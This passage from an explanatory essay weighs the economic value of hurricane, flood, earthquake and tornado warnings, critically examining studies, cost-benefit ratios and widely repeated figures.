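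After a firm evacuation order, people need about a day to pack, make arrangements for work and family, and leave. Traffic jams can then take another 10 to 20 hours to clear. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) gives 48 to 72 hours before the storm as the typical time for an evacuation decision. The National Hurricane Center issues its official warnings about 36 hours ahead, so officials often have to decide before a warning is issued.

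An evacuation costs about the same whether or not the hurricane comes. Taylor (2007), in a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, put the cost of fully evacuating the Marine Corps bases in eastern North Carolina at $30 million to $50 million. For civilian evacuations, a common rule of thumb is $1 million per mile of coast. Officials have to evacuate many miles of coast because they can't tell three days ahead where the storm will land. According to the Hurricane Center's figures for 2007, listed in *Roads or Radar* (Kim and Bickel, 2008), the circle with a two-in-three chance of containing the storm's centre had a radius of 69 nautical miles one day ahead, 124 two days ahead and 179 three days ahead.

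Regnier (2008), in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, used the paths of past Atlantic storms to work out how uncertainty about a storm's track affects evacuation decisions. Kim and Bickel report that an official who accepts no more than a 10 per cent chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must accept that at least 76 per cent of evacuations will be false alarms, or about three unnecessary evacuations for every necessary one. If major cities could decide 48 hours ahead instead of 72, the region around each would save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, assuming that each evacuation covers 460 miles of coast.

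Accuracy and lead time are partly interchangeable, although Molina and Rudik measured only accuracy. *Striving for Improvement* (Molina, Letson and colleagues, 2021) reports that track errors fell by more than 40 per cent in the improvement programme's first decade. If the three-day forecast improved by that much, its circle shrank from 179 nautical miles to about 107, which is smaller than the two-day circle of 2007. Officials could then act a day earlier with no more risk of a false alarm, or act at the same time as before with less risk of one.

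### The value of waiting

Under the cost-loss rule, an official acts once the chance of a strike exceeds the cost-loss ratio. The rule assumes a single decision, but an official facing a hurricane will get another forecast in six hours, and it will probably be more accurate. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, therefore modelled an official who considers future forecasts when deciding whether to act.

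Take an invented county three days from a possible strike. The chance of a hit is 30 per cent, evacuating now costs $100 million, and it would prevent a loss of $500 million. The cost-loss ratio is 0.2, so the simple rule is to go. Suppose, however, that tomorrow's forecast will either raise the chance to 60 per cent or rule out a strike, with equal probability. A late evacuation costs $110 million and leaves $50 million of the loss if the storm comes. The expected cost of waiting is then

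0.5 × ($110 million + 0.6 × $50 million) = $70 million

which is $30 million less than the cost of going now. Half the time, the county avoids evacuating at all. But if a late start left $150 million of the loss instead of $50 million, waiting would also cost $100 million and the advantage would disappear. The right choice depends on how much harm a late start does, and a strike probability alone can't settle that.

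Regnier and Harr applied their model to Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas. Planning for future forecasts reduced expected costs by up to 8 per cent, compared with reapplying the simple rule at each new forecast. This modest gain requires no improvement in the forecasts. The examples are conceptual, and the saving depends on each user's costs.

Officials can also reduce false alarms by shortening the time they need for an evacuation. Using real forecasts from 2014 to 2018, Regnier found that for some regions, every six hours cut from a decision lead time of 48 to 72 hours can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10 per cent. A county that opens both sides of a highway to outbound traffic might therefore have fewer false alarms even if forecasts don't improve. Kim and Bickel treat roads and forecasts as competing investments for this reason.

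### Track errors and household surveys

*Forecast Accuracy Matters for Hurricane Damage* (Martinez, 2020) studied errors in the predicted landfall location of American hurricanes since 1955. After using machine learning to identify the main causes of damage, such as housing density, central pressure and storm surge, Martinez found that larger errors were associated with more damage. Martinez estimated that better forecasts since 1970 had prevented about $82 billion of damage, more than the government spent on them.

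Martinez's statistical evidence is weaker than Molina and Rudik's. Martinez had fewer than 100 observations, because each hurricane counts only once. One table lists nine versions of the model, and the effect of forecast errors is significant at the usual 5 per cent level in only one of them and at the looser 10 per cent level in five more. When Martinez allowed for a handful of storms with unusually low damage, the estimated effect fell by almost half.

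Molina and Rudik also tested whether track errors affected damage in counties within 400 kilometres of the predicted path, and found no clear relationship. Both results may be right, because Martinez measured errors 12 hours before landfall, when there is almost no time to correct a miss, while Molina and Rudik averaged over one to three days. Martinez's data also include decades when forecasters made much larger errors. Still, if track errors cost as much as Martinez found, some effect should appear in the county data, so we should be less confident in the $82 billion than in the estimate for wind.

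Another approach is to ask people how much they value better forecasts. Molina and colleagues surveyed 4,650 people in areas that Hurricanes Florence and Michael had hit in 2018. They showed each person how forecasts might look in 2028 and asked whether they would vote for a random yearly tax of $1 to $50 per household to fund the improvement. They then asked again with a tax 20 per cent higher or lower, depending on the first answer. To keep forecasts improving at the recent rate for ten years, households would pay an average of $28.89 a year for wind, $26.07 for track and $21.63 for rain.

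*What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (FIU News, 2026) reports on a model for the military by Sneh Gulati and Buck Sampson that includes injuries and evacuation costs. The table compares the model's results with the others and gives yearly averages for the two estimates based on damage.

| Source | What it values | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rudik | Faster improvement in wind forecasts since 2007 | $2 billion per hurricane, or about $3.5 billion a year |
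| Martinez | Better track forecasts since 1970 | $82 billion in total, or about $1.8 billion a year |
| Molina and colleagues | Ten more years of better wind forecasts, to households in the Florence and Michael areas | $67 million a year |
| FIU News | A skilled forecast instead of an unskilled one, at a single military base | $200,000 to over $70 million per storm |

Much of the gap between the surveys and the damage studies comes from who and what they cover. The $67 million is only for the areas affected by two storms. But Molina and Rudik report that even across all the vulnerable parts of the country, surveys value recent improvements at only about $300 million a year, less than a tenth of their own estimate. Households answer for themselves, while insurers, businesses and the federal government bear much of the damage. A family with good insurance could sensibly refuse to pay $50 a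 year for forecasts that save its insurer thousands. Few people can know, too, how much a smaller error in the wind forecast would reduce their losses.

The damage studies are the better guide to how much the government should spend, since taxpayers and insurance customers also bear those losses. But the surveys can measure how much people would pay for less worry and fewer unnecessary evacuations, which damage records can't.

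## How much do flood warnings save?

Molina and Rudik measured the value of hurricane forecasts by comparing whole counties. For floods, the most detailed measured evidence comes from individual households in Germany, and it is less favorable to warnings. Kreibich, Hudson and Merz (2021), in *Knowing what to do substantially improves the effectiveness of flood early warning*, compared 4,468 households that had lost money in six floods between 2002 and 2013. At least an hour's warning made no detectable difference to losses, even when the warning contained helpful information. But warned households that also knew what to do lost about €3,800 less in contents and €10,000 less in damage to the building.

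Claims that flood warnings save 400 times their cost, or that a day's notice prevents 30 per cent of the damage, come from models.

### Matching one flooded household with another

Interviewers telephoned homes on flooded streets and asked about 180 questions, including how deep the water was, how early people had learned of the danger and what they had lost. Simply comparing warned and unwarned households would be misleading. For instance, homes on a large river usually get more notice than homes on a mountain stream, but the water may also stay in them longer.

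Kreibich and colleagues dealt with this by propensity score matching. They first estimated each household's propensity score, which is its probability of being in the warned group, from characteristics that might also affect its losses. These included the depth and duration of the water, the rarity of the flood, household size, social status, flood experience and earlier precautions. They then matched warned households with unwarned ones that had similar scores, and averaged the differences in loss. If a warned household with a score of 0.7 lost €12,000 and an unwarned one with the same score lost €15,000, that pair would suggest a saving of €3,000.

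There are several ways to choose the matches, such as taking the single closest household or a weighted average of many. Kreibich and colleagues tried five. The table gives the average change in the share of value lost, in percentage points.

| Household's situation | Contents | Building |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hour's warning | +3 | 0 |
| The same, with helpful information | +1 | 0 |
| At least one hour's warning, and knew what to do | −4 | −2 |

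Only the results in the last row are significant. The average household in the survey lost €17,000 on its contents (21 per cent of their value) and €48,000 on its building (11 per cent), so people who knew what to do saved roughly a fifth of each loss.

The evidence is stronger for contents than for buildings, since all five methods gave a significant reduction in the share of contents lost. The estimates in euros ranged from €1,400 to €5,000, and the lowest was not significant. For buildings, only three of the five estimates were significant. They all lay between €8,900 and €12,000, but one of the three, €8,900 with a standard error of €4,500, was barely significant. The five methods also use the same households, so their results are not independent.

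Warnings may reduce losses even for people who don't know how to respond. For buildings, the margin of error on the estimate for an hour's warning alone includes savings of up to about 3 per cent of the building's value, which is more than the estimate for people who knew what to do. The one-hour threshold also puts a family with 90 minutes' notice in the same group as one with three days, so the study can't be used to estimate the value of extra hours. The results are also a poor test of official warning services, because the study counts a call from a neighbour or the sight of the river rising as a warning.

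The data also omit some successful warnings. The interviewers ended the interview if a household had lost nothing, so they never counted a family that kept all the water out or a town that closed its flood gates in time.

### Which households knew what to do

The interviewers asked people to rate how clear it had been to them how to protect themselves, from 1 (completely clear) to 6 (completely unclear). Kreibich and colleagues counted answers of 1 or 2 as knowing what to do, then looked for characteristics that were associated with those answers.

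| Characteristic | Increase in the chance of knowing what to do |
|---|---|
| Had taken many precautions before the flood | 29 points |
| Received a warning with helpful information | 27 points |
| Had taken some precautions | 18 points |
| Had experienced a flood before | 18 points |
| Knew that the area could flood | 16 points |
| Thought private precautions were effective | 11 points |
| Received an official warning | 9 points |

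Older people were slightly more likely to know what to do, while income, home ownership and the number of children dropped out of the final model. Helpful information is near the top of this list, but it did not reduce losses by itself in the matching analysis. Perhaps it helps only some people work out what to do.

The first row matters most for dividing a budget between mitigation and warnings. Sealing a cellar or protecting an oil tank from flooding is mitigation, and earlier German studies estimated that such measures save up to €15,000 per household. If people who take these measures also learn how to respond, spending on mitigation makes warnings more valuable. Kreibich and colleagues draw this conclusion and recommend training and financial support for private precautions.

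The same pattern could arise because some people are more careful in general. Someone who has sealed the cellar probably also stays near the radio, has a strong neighbour to help move the freezer, and starts early. The matching accounts for earlier precautions only on a rough three-point scale, and it doesn't account for age or for the hours of warning beyond the first. Kreibich and colleagues accept that some selection bias may remain, especially in comparisons involving information and knowledge.

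Memory is another problem, because the interviews took place about 7 to 18 months after the floods. By then, families that had lost less may have been more likely to remember knowing what to do, whether or not they had known. For both reasons, I expect a training course would save a household less than €13,800, the sum of the two estimates.

Short notice does seem to stop some people from acting. A paper for the Copenhagen Consensus, a think tank that compares the costs and benefits of policies, reports that 65 per cent of flooded residents who took no protective measures said they had heard too late, and about 20 per cent had been away from home.

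### From 4 euros to 400

Most estimates of what flood warnings save don't start from households' actual losses. One widely used method, set out by Carsell and colleagues, starts with engineers' existing curves for the damage to a building at each depth of water. It then adjusts the damage for the hours available for protective action, so the estimated damage from three feet of water is lower if a house's owners have had half a day to move things. The warning system's benefit is the resulting drop in expected annual damage. Carsell and colleagues illustrated the method on the Sacramento River in California.

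This fits into ordinary flood planning, and Verkade and Werner used the resulting figures in Glasgow. But those figures depend on how much the analyst assumes people will save in each hour of warning, and the German results suggest that amount varies greatly with what people know.

The best-known European figure depends on the same assumption. The European Flood Awareness System forecasts floods up to ten days ahead and sends alerts to national and regional authorities, who decide what to do. *The monetary benefit of early flood warnings in Europe* (Pappenberger, Cloke and colleagues, 2015) puts the system's benefit at around €400 for each euro invested. Cloke (2017) gave only this figure when describing the work for the public, but the study's base case is €159 per euro, and its conclusion gives a range from €4 to €409.

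The range is so wide because the calculation multiplies several uncertain numbers together. In simplified form, it is

benefit per euro = yearly damage × share avoided × share of floods forecast × 12.5 / cost

where 12.5 is roughly the present value of one euro a year for 20 years at a 5 per cent discount rate. In the base case, floods do €3.3 billion of damage a year, a warning prevents 32.85 per cent of it, and the system forecasts 55 per cent of floods. That comes to about €600 million a year. Doubling any of these numbers doubles the ratio. The table shows what happens when Pappenberger and colleagues change one assumption at a time.

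| Assumption | Benefit per euro |
|---|---|
| Base case | €159 |
| Authorities only clear river channels (0.9% of damage avoided) | €4 |
| People only move belongings (5.7% avoided) | €28 |
| True damage is a tenth of the recorded figure | €16 |
| The system forecasts every flood | €286 |
| Damage is 2.54 times higher, to include indirect losses | €403 |

The figure of about 400 uses the most generous allowance for indirect losses, such as disrupted transport and effects on mental health. The figure of 4 assumes that people respond to warnings only by clearing channels, which is too pessimistic. If people only put up temporary barriers at their own homes, the return falls below the quoted range, to two cents per euro.

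The study attributes 32 of the 32.85 percentage points to operating flood defences, such as closing gates. Its base case doesn't include households moving their belongings. The German and European results therefore don't directly conflict, since the German result measures what families saved in flooded homes and the European one mostly assumes that officials keep the water out. But if the 32 per cent is wrong, the 159 is wrong in proportion, and Pappenberger and colleagues name the share of damage avoided as the largest source of uncertainty.

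Counting the whole saving as a benefit of the European system also pushes the ratio up, because it assumes that nobody would otherwise have had a warning. Central Germany has had a flood warning service since 1889, and most European countries have their own forecasts, so the extra benefit of a continental system must be smaller. The implied cost also seems low. Savings of €600 million a year are worth about €7.5 billion over 20 years after discounting, so a ratio of 159 implies that developing the system and running it for that long would cost less than €50 million.

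They also treat the cost of responding as negligible, so false alarms cost nothing in their estimate. When they re-ran the system on 2012 and 2013, it gave an average of 14.2 alerts a year, with 4.7 followed by floods and 9.5 false alarms. The operational record looks better, with 12.1 hits and 3.6 false alarms a year, but many alerts were never checked. If responding costs a fifth of what it saves when a flood comes, the net benefit falls by 60 per cent, using the re-run's figures and the formula from the Glasgow study, and the ratio drops from 159 to about 63.

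Even 63 to 1 would be an excellent return, and I think the system probably pays for itself. It costs so little compared with European flood damage that, on the base case's figures, it would break even by preventing about 0.1 per cent of that damage. The exact multiple is much less certain, and too uncertain to use for ranking the system against a flood wall.

Returns also depend on how often floods come. Pappenberger and colleagues cite estimated returns of 500 to 1 for Bangladesh and 176 to 1 for Thailand, but only 0.93 to 1 for Sri Lanka, where floods are less frequent. GFDRR's *Understanding the Economics of Flood Risk Reduction*, from a disaster fund managed by the World Bank, likewise concludes that warning systems rarely cost more than they save, but that a system is unlikely to pay for itself if it is built for an event that comes once in 200 years.

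### Where the 30 per cent came from

International organisations often say that 24 hours' notice of a disaster cuts the damage by 30 per cent. The Global Commission on Adaptation's *Adapt Now* (2019), a report on preparing for climate change, makes the claim twice about "a coming storm or heat wave" and gives no reference either time. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, repeats it in *Weather forecasts and early warnings*.

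In PreventionWeb's *Are we stating the facts?*, first published in 2023, Liz Stephens traced the figure's source to a 2012 World Bank study. The study reproduced the Day curve, a graph of damage against warning time from the 1970 report on the Susquehanna basin. Stephens concluded that people should stop using the figure because it describes floods in a single American river basin half a century ago.

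The evidence is even thinner than that suggests, because Day simulated the savings rather than observing them. Day had developed the approach with Bugliarello, Ho and Houghton (1969), using damage curves for homes, a supermarket and a railway yard, and had applied it to 650 homes in Meadville, Pennsylvania. This work doesn't cover wind damage to roofs, and flood precautions such as moving furniture upstairs don't help in a heat wave.

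Other estimates don't agree on 30 per cent either. Pappenberger and colleagues list savings of 4 to 40 per cent for flood warnings 48 hours ahead. Their own figure of 32.85 per cent is close to Day's but doesn't confirm it, because it measures savings from flood gates and barriers rather than savings on furniture. For cyclones in Samoa, IRDR's *Early warning system could reduce cyclone losses by 80 percent* (2019) reports savings of up to 20 per cent with one day's notice and 80 per cent with two. If that were right, the second day would save three times as much as the first, whereas the savings in Day's curve level off.

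Stephens had similar trouble with two related claims. The tenfold return on early warning systems seems to come from estimates for weather services as a whole, including their value to farming and transport. For disasters alone, the World Bank study estimates benefits of 1 to 5.5 times the cost. The $800 million that would supposedly equip developing countries with warning systems appears to be a yearly cost for five years, which later versions of the claim present as a single payment.

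Better evidence may be slow to arrive. *Economic Value of Flood Forecasts and Early Warning Systems* found 66 studies from more than 15 countries, published over half a century. Almost half relied on expert judgement or surveys to estimate how well warnings work. The review concludes that evidence on the value of avoided damage is limited, particularly for the United States.

### Lives

Molinari, Ballio and Menoni (2013), in *Modelling the benefits of flood emergency management measures in reducing damages*, describe saving lives as the first aim of emergency management and limiting damage as the second, although their calculations, like most, put a value only on damage. Warnings are likely to do better at saving lives, because a person can walk to safety on high ground in a few minutes but a house can't be moved.

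The most striking evidence comes from Bangladesh. In 1970 a cyclone killed hundreds of thousands of people in what is now that country, many of them in the storm surge. After independence, the country invested in forecasting, shelters and a network of coastal volunteers. When Cyclone Amphan, which was similarly strong, struck the same area in 2020, 26 people died there. Warnings don't explain the whole drop in deaths, since a warning is of little use on a flat coast without a shelter to run to. Still, a drop this large is hard to explain without warnings.

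The September 2024 floods in Central Europe killed fewer people than earlier floods despite heavier rain. Researchers linked this partly to better emergency management, according to Water News Europe's *Early warning systems worked well during Central European floods*.

Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence. The WMO estimates that death rates from disasters are nearly six times higher where warning coverage is limited or moderate than where it is substantial or comprehensive. Countries with poor warnings also tend to have weaker houses, roads and hospitals, so better warnings alone wouldn't close the gap. The World Bank's estimate that better warning systems could save 23,000 lives a year in developing countries has the same weakness, because the Bank assumes that these systems would lower death rates to Europe's level.

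There is much stronger evidence that flood warnings prevent deaths than that they prevent illness or injury. Public Health Wales' *Are flood early warning systems effective for mitigating the health impacts* (2024) found only one relevant study, in which people who had received a flood warning were no healthier afterwards than people who hadn't.

False alarms may increase deaths by teaching people to ignore warnings. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, studied 127 municipalities in the 2018 floods in western Japan. Places with a higher share of false alarms had more deaths, more injuries and larger property losses, while missed floods had no clear effect. But they had false alarm rates only for four whole prefectures, and had to calculate those rates from the same floods. Almost any other difference between the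 prefectures could produce the same result, so the study does little more than justify further research.

### Texas, July 2025

The floods in central Texas on July 4, 2025 show that a timely warning can still fail to prevent deaths. The US National Weather Service put the area under a flood watch the previous afternoon. At 1:14 a.m. it issued a flash flood warning for Kerr County, which triggered alerts on mobile phones, and at 4:03 a.m. it declared a flash flood emergency, its most serious category. Before dawn the Guadalupe River rose about 26 feet in 45 minutes. More than 130 people died across the region, including 27 campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the river.

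The National Weather Service says its warnings came more than three hours before serious flooding, but many people near the river had almost no lead time. It was the middle of the night on a holiday weekend, mobile coverage was patchy, and the county had no flood sirens along the river. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter asked the dispatcher to send residents the county's own telephone alert, and the dispatcher replied that a supervisor would have to approve it. Some residents received that alert only hours later. The county's emergency management coordinator testified to state legislators that month about being ill and asleep when the flood began.

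The hours between the first warning and the flood were enough for people to walk uphill, if someone had woken them. A siren, or an official on duty with authority to send the alert, would probably have saved more lives that night than another hour's notice. A better forecast might also have helped, since nobody predicted exactly where the heaviest rain would fall.

*Learning from the past in moving to the future* (2023), a review of the deadliest and costliest disasters of this century, had already found that the largest gaps tend to be in communicating the risk and in people's ability to respond, and less often in the forecast. It recommends spending to help people receive, understand and act on warnings.

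### Cash before the flood

Some people hear the warning and know what to do, but can't afford to do it. Kreibich and colleagues note that money had little influence on how German households responded, but that this may be different in poorer countries. Humanitarian agencies have therefore begun to pay people when a forecast passes an agreed threshold, so they can buy food, move animals or travel before the water arrives.

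Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill, Stefan Dercon and Ben Brunckhorst studied cash payments sent before a flood in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021). In July 2020, with severe flooding forecast on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households. Compared with similar households the programme hadn't reached, recipients were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were still eating better, and they had lost fewer assets and borrowed less on expensive terms.

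The programme didn't choose recipients at random, so the households it didn't reach may have differed in ways that also affected how they coped. The main comparison is between people who got the money and people who didn't, and $53 helps a poor family whenever it arrives, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from paying before the flood. To find that out, an agency would have to randomly assign households to receive the same amount either before or after the flood.

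## What can people do with seconds or minutes of warning?

Earthquake alerts arrive seconds before the shaking, and tornado warnings usually arrive minutes before the tornado. People can't move their belongings out of a house or evacuate a city in that time, so these warnings mostly prevent injuries and deaths. Someone with a few seconds can get under a table, and a family with ten minutes can reach a shelter if there is one nearby. Earthquake alerts most help people who are willing to act before anyone knows whether the shaking will be dangerous.

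### How an alert overtakes an earthquake

An earthquake sends out fast, fairly weak P waves and slower S waves, which do most of the damage. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, a replay of the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye, uses speeds of 6 kilometres a second for P waves and 3.5 for S waves. Sensors near the epicentre (the point on the surface above where the rock starts to break) pick up the P waves. A computer then estimates the earthquake's location and size and sends an alert. The alert travels at close to the speed of light, so it can reach a distant town before the S waves do.

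Suppose the nearest sensor is 10 kilometres from the epicentre, and the system takes 5 seconds to analyse the signal and deliver the alert. The P waves reach the sensor after 1.7 seconds, so the alert arrives 6.7 seconds after the earthquake begins, and

warning time = distance ÷ 3.5 − 6.7 seconds

The last column of the table shows what most people could do in about that time, according to *The Cost-Effectiveness of a Public Californian Earthquake Early Warning System* (Gobbato, Shome and Woo, 2017).

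| Distance from epicentre | S waves arrive after | Warning | Time enough to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 7.1 seconds | 0.5 seconds | a safe spot a few steps away, at best |
| 50 km | 14.3 seconds | 7.6 seconds | a safe place in the same room |
| 75 km | 21.4 seconds | 14.8 seconds | a safe place in the next room |
| 100 km | 28.6 seconds | 21.9 seconds | a safer place elsewhere on the same floor |

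Within about 23 kilometres of the epicentre, the S waves arrive before the alert. Seismologists call this area the blind zone, and it often includes the places with the worst shaking. Jiang (2025) reported in *Faster quake alerts, wider coverage* that China's national system can send alerts six to seven seconds after an earthquake begins. Its blind zone would therefore be about the same size. In Israel, the blind zone extends about 25 kilometres. If a serious earthquake struck near the northern Dead Sea, Jerusalem would get 4 to 5 seconds of warning and Tel Aviv, about 60 kilometres farther away, would get 21, according to Israel Hayom's *Military adds earthquakes to public alerts system* (2022).

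An earthquake alert warns people of an earthquake that has already begun, much as a gauge upstream warns a town of a flood that has not yet reached it. This differs from a prediction, which would give the time, place and size of an earthquake before it started. Nobody can make such predictions reliably.

### Waiting for certainty uses up the warning

Small and large earthquakes start in much the same way, but some grow large because the break keeps spreading along the fault, sometimes for more than a minute. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) calculated how much warning is possible if nobody can tell at the start how far the break will spread. They assumed an ideal system that locates the earthquake instantly, sends alerts without delay and estimates the earthquake's size in half the time it takes to grow that large.

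In the main example, a magnitude 8 earthquake starts off the coast of northern California and spreads south along the San Andreas fault past San Francisco. Shaking is measured as a percentage of g, the acceleration due to gravity.

| San Francisco gets an alert once the system expects | Time since the start | Magnitude so far | Warning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light shaking (2% of g) | 20 seconds | 7.0 | 48 seconds |
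| 5% of g | 38 seconds | 7.4 | 33 seconds |
| 10% of g | 54 seconds | 7.6 | 19 seconds |
| Very strong shaking (20% of g) | 67 seconds | 7.7 | 8 seconds |

Residents who want an alert only for very strong shaking get 8 seconds of warning. Those who accept alerts for light shaking get 48 seconds, but they will also get alerts for earthquakes that stop growing long before they threaten the city, as most do.

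San Francisco gets an unusually long warning in this example because the earthquake starts so far away. In a simpler model that treats the earthquake as a single point, a person 65 kilometres away who acts only when sure that shaking will reach at least 10 per cent of g must wait about 18 seconds. The S waves arrive after 18.6 seconds, so that person gets almost no warning. A person 100 kilometres away who will act on expected shaking of 2 per cent of g waits only 4 seconds and gets nearly 25 seconds of warning.

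Some people have had much more than 8 seconds of warning before strong shaking. In the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Türkiye in 2023, a phone app called Earthquake Network gave users up to 58 seconds, according to *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*. This fits the theory, because the app sends an alert when phones near the epicentre start to shake, before it is clear how large the earthquake will become.

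Meier and others also tested three alert methods on records from more than 200 Japanese earthquakes. According to Temblor's *How good is earthquake early warning?*, about half of the places with the strongest shaking would have had at least five seconds' notice, and the other half would have received the alert too late.

### How many false alerts are worth having?

Even if a warning system could measure each earthquake's final size immediately, it would still make mistakes, because one earthquake can easily shake a given spot twice as hard as another of the same size at the same distance. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, simulated 10 million Californian earthquakes to find out how users should respond to this uncertainty.

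The table shows their results for a user who suffers damage when shaking exceeds 20 per cent of g. Their cost calculation is equivalent to the one Verkade and Werner used for floods in Glasgow. The last three columns use it to convert the earthquake alert rates into a net saving, as a share of the avoidable loss, for three cost-loss ratios.

| Act when the chance of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Net saving, ratio 0.01 | Net saving, ratio 0.2 | Net saving, ratio 0.5 |
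|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% | −49% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Acting only when damage is more likely than not misses 72 per cent of damaging earthquakes. Small earthquakes are so common that the few which shake a place unexpectedly hard outnumber the large ones expected to do damage. Someone who ducks under a desk loses a few seconds and may avoid a falling bookcase, so the first column of savings applies to them, and they should act on a small chance of damage. A printing firm that spends $200 stopping its presses to prevent a $1,000 jam has a cost-to-loss ratio of 0.2 and gains less, even with the best threshold.

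False alerts would be few in absolute terms. A typical place in California feels at least light shaking about twice a decade, and a system with an excellent chance of catching both earthquakes would send about four false alerts in that time (Lin, 2019, *Earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms but it's still worth it*).

Even one false alert could be too costly for a nuclear power station. Minson and colleagues put the cost of an emergency reactor shutdown at more than $250 million, not counting the reduction in the reactor's lifetime. They take this figure from a 2016 paper on nuclear sites and don't break it down. If the figure is right, shutting down on a 10 per cent chance of damaging shaking would make sense only if it prevented at least $2.5 billion of losses when the shaking came.

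Easy actions can also hurt people when a million people take them at once. Israel's air-raid sirens provide unusually good data on this. *Injuries while seeking shelter during air raid sirens* reports 1,155 ambulance responses for injuries and anxiety during sirens in the 2021 Gaza war and the first four weeks of the war that began in October 2023. None of these injuries came directly from missiles.

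*The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off* used data on injuries during missile attacks to estimate the harm from unnecessary earthquake alerts. Early alerts, many of them unnecessary, led to much lower injury costs than alerts sent later, with more certainty. One weakness of the comparison is that running to a shelter probably causes more falls than ducking under a desk. Early alerts might therefore do even less harm in countries that teach people to stay where they are during an earthquake.

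False alerts could also teach people to ignore real ones. Israel's first public earthquake alert went to more than a million people on October 26, 2024, after the system misclassified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people shortly afterwards, including some outside the alerted area. Most still intended to follow the official guidance, though they were less forgiving of a false earthquake alert than of a false missile alert. This is encouraging, but the survey recorded only what people said after one false alert, so it can't show how they would act after many.

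### Is an earthquake warning system worth its cost?

Three studies have examined the uses of earthquake warnings in California, with quite different methods. For *California Earthquake Early Warning System Benefit Study*, Johnson, Rabinovici and colleagues (2016) held 18 interviews with 24 organisations from 14 sectors, including utilities and transport. The study identified 14 promising kinds of use, from stopping industrial machinery to warning the public. The system was expected to cost $28 million to build and $17 million a year to run. Everyone interviewed thought the benefit to society would be very high, but the uses were mostly hypothetical and the study didn't quantify the benefit.

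Gobbato and colleagues at RMS, a company that models catastrophes, produced a figure by adapting its earthquake casualty model to include warnings. They ran half a million simulations of each of several large earthquakes, assuming that people with more seconds of warning were more likely to find shelter. In the simulations, warnings saved only people in buildings that were damaged but didn't collapse, where falls and toppling furniture can kill.

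If southern California's 1857 earthquake happened again, at 8:20 a.m., a warning might save about 100 people indoors. In a repeat of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, it might save only about 20, because the quake would strike at 5:12 a.m. and the city would be in the blind zone, where shaking arrives before the warning. Weighted by the probability of each earthquake, the expected benefit of warnings in California is more than 50 lives saved over 30 years, worth more than $500 million at $10 million a life.

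They also estimated the savings from preventing fires. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake in southern California might start 1,600 fires and burn $40 billion of property. If warnings let people prevent 1 per cent of the fires, that would save $400 million, or $40 million after allowing for the 10 per cent chance of such an earthquake in 30 years. This brings the total benefits to $540 million, compared with costs of about $521 million for a system that also covers the Pacific Northwest.

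On these figures the system roughly breaks even, before counting lives saved in Oregon and Washington or the several hundred serious injuries it might prevent. But the 1 per cent is an assumption, and the estimate of lives saved is high by historical standards. Earthquakes killed just over 200 people in California in the 60 years before the study, and the RMS team thought that warnings would probably have saved fewer than half of them, or at most about 50 lives per 30 years. The team defends the higher forecast partly by arguing that the next half-century may have more earthquakes than the last. It also claims that spending the same budget on strengthening buildings would prevent fewer casualties, but shows no calculation.

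The newest analysis, *California Earthquake Early Warning System (CEEWS) Benefit-Cost Assessment* (Rabinovici, 2025), estimates that each earthquake brings a benefit of $574 for every person who gets a phone alert at least 10 seconds ahead in a place where shaking reaches intensity VI, which is strong enough to cause slight damage. This counts avoided physical injuries and post-traumatic stress. Rabinovici did the work with researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and presented it to the state's advisory board on earthquake warnings.

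An earthquake that gave a million such people 10 seconds of warning would produce $574 million of benefit, enough to cover more than 30 years of running costs at the 2016 estimate. But strong shaking and 10 seconds of warning tend not to occur together, because the strongest shaking is usually close to the fault, where there is little notice. The average benefit per Californian per earthquake is therefore much less than $574. The presentation also says that benefits exceed costs by at least 20 to 1, but this ratio is based on what the public would be willing to pay to have the system, not on the value of avoided injuries.

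A much stronger claim is that 10 seconds of warning cuts casualties by 39 per cent. In 2019 the NZ Herald carried a sponsored article from China's *People's Daily* that attributed the claim to "a new study". PreventionWeb's *China builds world's largest earthquake early warning system* traces it to research published in the *Northwestern Seismological Journal* in 2002. The same research put the reduction at 14 per cent for 3 seconds of warning and 63 per cent for 20.

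All three percentages fit one formula exactly, to the nearest whole number:

share of casualties avoided = 1 − e^(−t/20)

where t is the warning in seconds. Counts of real casualties would hardly fall so neatly on a curve, so the figures almost certainly come from a model. The same formula would have a one-minute warning prevent 95 per cent of casualties, which is hard to believe for people on the upper floors of buildings that collapse. The percentages also apply only to people who get the warning, and nobody in the blind zone does. A later Chinese model of the city of Lanzhou, *Effectiveness evaluation and social benefits analyses on earthquake early warning system*, identified shrinking the blind zone as critical to making warnings more effective.

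### Why tornado warnings stop helping after about 15 minutes

The earthquake estimates all depend on assumptions about how many people a warning would save. Tornado researchers can instead compare casualties from tornadoes with and without warnings, because the United States has more than 1,200 tornadoes a year. *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2008) studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2002 and found that warnings reduced injuries by over 40 per cent at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but tornadoes with longer warnings killed more people than tornadoes with no warning.

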